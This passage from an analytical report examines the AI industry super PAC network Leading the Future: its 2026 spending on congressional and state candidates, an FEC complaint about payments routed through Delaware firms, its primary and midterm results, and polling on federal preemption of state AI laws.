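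| Jay Obernolte (R), California 23rd District | $260,000 | Energy and Commerce; Science, Space and Technology | Lead sponsor of the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act |
| Nathaniel Moran (R), Texas 1st District | $200,000 | Ways and Means | Voted for the budget bill; co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act |

The budget vote is weak evidence because members were voting on taxes and spending as well as AI, and almost all of them followed their party. But the network did help some Democrats who had voted against a bill containing the moratorium. Torres was among three Democrats it endorsed in May 2026, all of whom had said that AI needed regulation.

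Obernolte fits the network's stated aim better than anyone else in the table because he is the lead sponsor of the two most developed preemption proposals in Congress. American Mission disclosed its spending for him by May 25, ten days before the first draft was released. A 269-page bill takes longer than that to write, so the money cannot have produced the proposal. The network was more likely helping a member who already agreed with it. But it spent less than 1 percent of its campaign total on supporting Obernolte, about a twentieth of what it spent for Graham.

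Moran's case is harder to explain if the network wanted to weaken regulation. Judging by its name, the AI Kill Switch Act would require that someone be able to shut AI systems down, one of the duties that technology companies opposed in California. Hashim and Irwin cite the $200,000 for Moran as a sign that the network had strayed from its original mission. But a member can want both a strict federal rule and an end to differing state rules, so the bill does not put Moran at odds with preemption. The race was also uncompetitive, and the network may simply have wanted to be on good terms with someone who was going to win.

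Committee seats explain little of the spending pattern. The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the 2025 moratorium and handles much of the House's technology legislation. Its members include Obernolte and two Democrats the network supported, Rob Menendez of New Jersey (about $650,000) and Yvette Clarke of New York (almost $290,000). The three together received about $1.2 million, less than the network spent on Jackson, who had no seat in Congress and lost the primary. Leading the Future seems to have been investing in the next Congress rather than trying to pass a particular bill in 2026, since a group with that aim would probably have concentrated on the members who could vote on the bill in committee.

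The network also endorsed some members without spending much on them. In April 2026 it endorsed five House Democrats: Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Sam Liccardo and Jimmy Gomez of California, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, and Clarke. Only Clarke later appeared among the candidates on whom it spent substantial sums. An endorsement wins few votes for a member with a safe seat, but the member learns from it that money would be available in a difficult year. The network also endorsed Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who must have voted to remove the moratorium in July 2025, because Thom Tillis was the only senator to vote against removing it.

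### Whether the money bought anything

Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leaders to political groups. It argues that election spending often shapes what winning candidates do in office, and that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". That may be true in general, but the records do not yet show that donations have shaped policy on preemption.

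A test of the money's effect would compare how similar members with and without the network's support voted on preemption. No suitable vote exists, because the House has never voted on preemption separately and the Senate vote of July 2025 took place before the network launched. Even with a suitable vote, the comparison would be difficult because the network can choose candidates who already agree with it. Their votes would then match its wishes even if the money had changed nothing.

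The network's choice of races also makes it hard to measure its effect on elections. American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, but both would probably have won their primaries anyway. Their races were never close, and Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that both won outright, avoiding the runoff Texas requires when nobody gets a majority.

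Spending on a candidate who was sure to win could still earn the new member's gratitude or access to their office. It could also build a winning record that impresses other candidates. The filings look the same in each case because they list a date, an amount, a candidate and a purpose such as "media placement", so the donors' reasons have to come from other evidence.

Spending could also have an effect that doesn't appear in the filings. A legislator might drop a strict AI bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was, without the network spending anything against that legislator. Nobody has shown that this happened, and legislators have an obvious reason not to admit it.

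### State races

Leading the Future's spending on state races is much harder to follow than its federal spending, because each state has its own disclosure rules. By mid-August 2026, AI-focused super PACs of all kinds had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million in federal races, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). The count leaves out state races.

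In May the network endorsed 16 state legislators, all Republicans, in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. It planned to support them with "paid awareness campaigns" by Build American AI, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Because these were issue advertisements by a nonprofit, the network did not have to disclose what it spent on each legislator.

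The list does not include New York, California, Illinois or Ohio, the four states where the organizers had planned to begin. New York, California and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, and Democrats control their legislatures. Republican legislators may have seemed easier to persuade, and they may have needed more persuading than outsiders might expect, since members of both parties have sponsored state AI bills. But if the network's main concern had been existing state laws, it would have had more reason to support candidates in those three states.

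Leading the Future transferred $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee that the Tech Oversight Project expected to spend money in the race for governor. This is the clearest figure for a state race, but it doesn't show which candidate benefited.

Meta, which is not part of the network, spent more openly on state races. Its committees had spent $1.9 million by June, including on legislative races in Texas and four in Illinois. They paid directly for campaign advertisements and mail, so the spending appeared in state filings. Two other Meta committees, with $65 million, had not yet begun to spend.

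### The complaint about payments through Delaware companies

Super PACs must disclose their donors and the recipients of their spending. In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that Think Big and American Mission had used newly created companies to hide the real recipients of their money.

Most of the two committees' spending went through two companies registered in Delaware. American Mission reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group after December 2025, and Think Big paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The payments covered advertising time, production and consulting, among other things. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the center, told The Intercept that such a wide mix suggested other firms were doing the work and might not "want to be identified in FEC reports".

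The dispute depends on what Summit Ridge and Lantern do. If they are agencies that plan and produce the campaigns, the filings name the businesses that the committees hired. If they only pass the money on, the filings omit the consultants, pollsters and advertising firms that received it. Both companies are new and offer a wide range of services, which is reason to suspect the second possibility but does not prove it. Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal.

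The complaint matters because a super PAC and a campaign can coordinate illegally through a shared consultant. When a super PAC names only a new company as its supplier, rival candidates and reporters cannot check whether the people behind the advertisements also worked for the candidate they helped. The complaint does not concern the donors or the candidates, both of whom the filings name.

The FEC could demand the companies' records and find out. But in late October 2026 the commission still had no quorum, so the election took place without any ruling on the payments.

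## Election results and opinion polls

Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates by the end of June 2026. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. The one who lost was evidently Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who ran in Illinois's 2nd District. In November the network's candidates did well in safe seats and badly in close ones.

### The primaries

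The winning run began in March with two Republicans in Texas and one in North Carolina. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) said all three seats were so Republican that the primary winners were almost certain to reach Congress. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, called the winners future "champions for innovation in Congress".

The network's candidates won 25 of 26 decided primaries, but this doesn't prove that the network influenced the results, because a group can get such a record by choosing favorites. Several of the candidates were sitting members of Congress, who rarely lose primaries. If, for illustration, each of the 26 candidates had a 95 percent chance of winning without the network's help, about 25 would be expected to win.

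A win rate also counts every race the same, regardless of how much was spent on it. *Election results*, part of the tracker that the writer Molly White runs at Citation Needed, covers AI and crypto super PACs together. It lists 88 congressional seats where those groups had spent money in the primaries. They got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their money went to the winning side, because they had spent small sums in many easy races and large sums in a few hard ones.

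Some of the primaries the network got involved in were competitive, even for seats that looked safe in November. In the spring it promised $1.5 million for three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. All three faced challengers, and Fox News reported that outside money "could prove decisive". One of the three, Aaron Flint, won the nomination in Montana's 1st District. Both the network's support and President Trump's endorsement may have helped him.

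The count of 28 leaves out the network's most expensive campaign because that campaign aimed to defeat Alex Bores. Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote, according to Fortune (2026). On election night, Lasher told the AI companies on both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the campaign had even helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. However, little-known candidates often rise in the polls as a vote approaches, and Bores also had millions of dollars in support from the rival network, Public First, so the effect of the backlash is hard to separate from these other factors.

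Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill he had sponsored. Axios reported that he also won a state Senate race in June, after months of criticizing AI super PACs. One state race is thin evidence, but it shows that a Republican can sponsor an AI bill and still win.

### The November results in safe and close seats

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that AI and crypto super PACs went undefeated in races they "were always going to win". The winners included two Democrats whom Leading the Future had endorsed, Ritchie Torres of New York and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. White's tracker treats a general election as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one party, and they had rated both of these seats solidly Democratic.

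At least four of the network's candidates faced close general elections, and three of them lost. The vote shares in the table come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), published the day after the election, so final counts may differ slightly.

| Race | Candidate the network supported | Result | Vote share, candidate–opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Lost to Annie Andrews (D) | 46.7%–51.1% |
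| North Carolina 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost to Don Davis (D) | About 46.8%–50.1% |
| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Lost to Sam Forstag (D) | 45.7%–51.5% |
| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Beat Scott Singer (R) | 51.5%–46.4% |

Graham's defeat was the most expensive of these for the network, which had spent more on that race than on supporting any other candidate. Andrews used the network's support to attack Graham as "Data Center Darline". The attack was easy to make because Building the Future, the network's super PAC for data centers, was one of the groups paying for Graham's advertisements.

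In North Carolina, the network spent its money on Buckhout's primary, and its victory there in March looked like a guaranteed seat in Congress. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC partly funded by OpenAI employees, then spent $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Flint's district in Montana had also looked safe, and Fox News had called it "reliably Republican".

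These two seats are hard to classify as safe or competitive. Both races were close by November, so the losses don't count against the network's perfect record in safe seats. But the network had good reason to expect to win both when it chose its candidates.

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which the network modeled itself, also did better in races where its candidate was favored than in competitive ones. A spokesman said Fairshake had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White, whose count differs slightly, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites and 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's money went to losing candidates.

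White's combined totals for AI and crypto look even worse, but they are a poor measure of Leading the Future's performance. By the morning after the election, AI and crypto groups had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called, spending $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of the $74.7 million was crypto spending on Ohio's Senate election, which the Democrat Sherrod Brown won. Without Ohio, the groups would have spent more on the winning side than on the losing side.

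### What a Democratic wave can and can't show

Party affiliation explains the results of the network's close races better than AI does. All three Republicans in the table lost, and the Democrat won. Democrats also won in places where AI groups had spent little or nothing. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands. One was a Senate seat in Kansas, which Democrats had not won since 1932.

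The national climate was also a little more than four points better for Democrats than public information had suggested, according to *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026). Graham lost by 4.4 points and Buckhout by about 3.3. A difference of that size could account for most or all of either margin, even if no voter changed sides over AI.

Even voters who objected to the network's money may not have been objecting to preemption. The "Data Center Darline" attack was about data centers, which use a lot of electricity, not about whether states or Congress should regulate AI models. The network's own advertisements seldom gave voters a reason to think about that question. Fortune (2026) reported in March that AI and crypto groups in the Illinois primaries promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies, and only occasionally mentioned their industries. Their spending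 still became controversial because of who was paying for it.

For the same reasons, the network's wins do not show that voters support preemption. Torres would have kept a solidly Democratic seat whatever voters thought of state AI laws. A fairer test would compare Republicans whom the network supported with similar Republicans in similar districts whom it did not. If the first group did worse, the network's support might have been a liability. Three losses in close races are too few to learn much from this comparison.

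### The two networks' accounts

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), but its own results were mixed. In Florida, it supported Singer, the Republican who lost to Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future backed. This was the only race in the table where the two networks supported opposing candidates. In Alabama, Public First had spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, but he lost in November even though the district's new boundaries favored Republicans.

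Public First did better in Colorado's 8th District, where it spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. It also supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican who won a close race. But most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, which again suggests that a candidate's party mattered more than which AI network supported them.

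Leading the Future does not appear to have published an account of the November results. After the New York primary in June, Josh Vlasto did not celebrate Bores's defeat and said only that the network would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework. Calvin took this as a sign that the network knew it hadn't caused the defeat. Vlasto could equally have been tactful, since the network had no reason to offend Lasher, the likely new member.

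The network could fairly claim some success in November. It had wanted allies in both parties, and several of its candidates will sit in the new Congress. But in October, Stan reports, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Polls on AI and on who should regulate it

The most direct polling claim about state AI laws comes from the Tech Oversight Project, an opponent of preemption, which said in April 2026 that voters favored letting states write AI laws by two to one. Its press release does not include the pollster, the poll's date, the sample or the question. The group also called preemption "universally hated" in the release, but its own figure contradicts this, since a two-to-one margin means that a third of voters with an opinion opposed letting states do so.

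The wording matters because support for state laws is not the same as opposition to every federal ceiling. There are at least three questions a pollster could ask, and each corresponds to something Congress has considered:

| Choice offered to voters | Closest proposal in Congress | What a majority for the states would show |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws, or no AI-specific rules | The 2025 moratorium | Voters want some regulation |
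| State AI laws, or one federal law with binding duties | The FRONTIER Act | Voters prefer state control even when the federal rules are substantial |
| A federal minimum that states may exceed, or one uniform federal rule | House plans from November 2026 | Voters prefer a floor to a ceiling |

People who want AI companies to have some legal duties would very likely choose state laws over no rule. If the alternative were a federal law with audits and incident reports, some of them could choose Congress, since that law would also cover people in states that have done nothing. Others might want both. The two-to-one figure doesn't show how many people would change their answer, because the release gives only one side of the choice. The figure is reasonable evidence against a moratorium but weak evidence against the FRONTIER Act.

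The choice of question also affects how important AI seems to have been in the election. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI ranked last in its post-election polling among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent, but the headline figure in EPIC's *Tech Insider* item is that 56 percent cited AI in their vote. Both could be right, since few people would choose AI as their main reason for voting but many might say it played some part.

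When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Mills doesn't describe the sample or give the question's full wording. As Mills describes it, the question assumed there should be a crackdown and asked only which industries to target. The answers therefore measure AI's unpopularity relative to other industries, but not how many people want new laws or which level of government they think should write them.

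Other reports of public hostility to the AI industry also don't show whether voters prefer state or federal regulation. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a huge majority in each party that wants politicians to take on the industry, but these voters might support a strict state law or a strict federal one. Hashim and Irwin conclude that preemption without an equivalent federal standard is now politically "untenable" because voters overwhelmingly want regulation. That fits the evidence better than a claim that voters reject preemption in any form.

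The results on data centers were much clearer. The side opposed to development won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests about them on election day. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

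The votes were a defeat for the network's data center campaign, but they are a weaker guide to opinion on preemption. They took place where data centers were already a local dispute, so they are not a representative national sample. They also concerned land, water and electricity, which even the White House's preemption proposal would leave to the states. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, cautioned against reading the votes as a national mandate because some areas want data centers.

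### What the Democratic majorities change

Democrats will control both chambers from January 3, 2027. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) argues that this closes the Republicans' path to preemption for at least two years. The 2025 moratorium and the defense bill attempt both relied on Republican leaders' control of the agenda. Democratic leaders will now set the agenda, and Democrats will chair the committees that write AI legislation.

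Democrats would still need Republican votes to pass their own version, a federal floor, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans began the election with 53 of its 100 seats. If they lost seven and Democrats kept all of theirs, Democrats would have 54 seats and would need six Republican votes.

Trump could then veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. On election night, NBC News projected that Democrats would win at most 244 House seats, so at least 46 House Republicans would have to vote to override, along with 13 Republican senators if Democrats hold 54 Senate seats.

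Trump can veto a new federal law, but a veto leaves state laws in place, so it helps supporters of preemption much less than opponents of federal regulation. Leading the Future needs Congress to act, because the New York, California and Illinois laws remain in force if Congress does nothing. Rijo therefore expects state regulation to survive and probably expand.

A bargain is still possible, because many Democrats want federal duties for AI companies and Trump wants one national standard. If Democrats accepted some preemption, Trump might sign duties that he would otherwise veto. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Rijo thinks a new federal regime is unlikely. They disagree partly because the outcome depends on what Trump would accept, and his recent statements conflict.

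In such a negotiation, the Democrats the network supported could be more useful to it than the Republicans it supported, because Torres, Gottheimer and Moskowitz will belong to the majority, whose leaders choose which bills reach the House floor. This is the strongest argument for the network's decision to spend on both parties. But the three may be grateful for the campaign help and still not vote for a weak federal ceiling.

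The new majorities can also make it harder for the administration to act against state laws on its own. Democrats will be able to subpoena officials, negotiate over agency budgets and, in the Senate, reject nominees. They could use these powers to question the Justice Department about its lawsuits or the Commerce Department about broadband money. They can't repeal Trump's executive order without passing a law, which he could veto.
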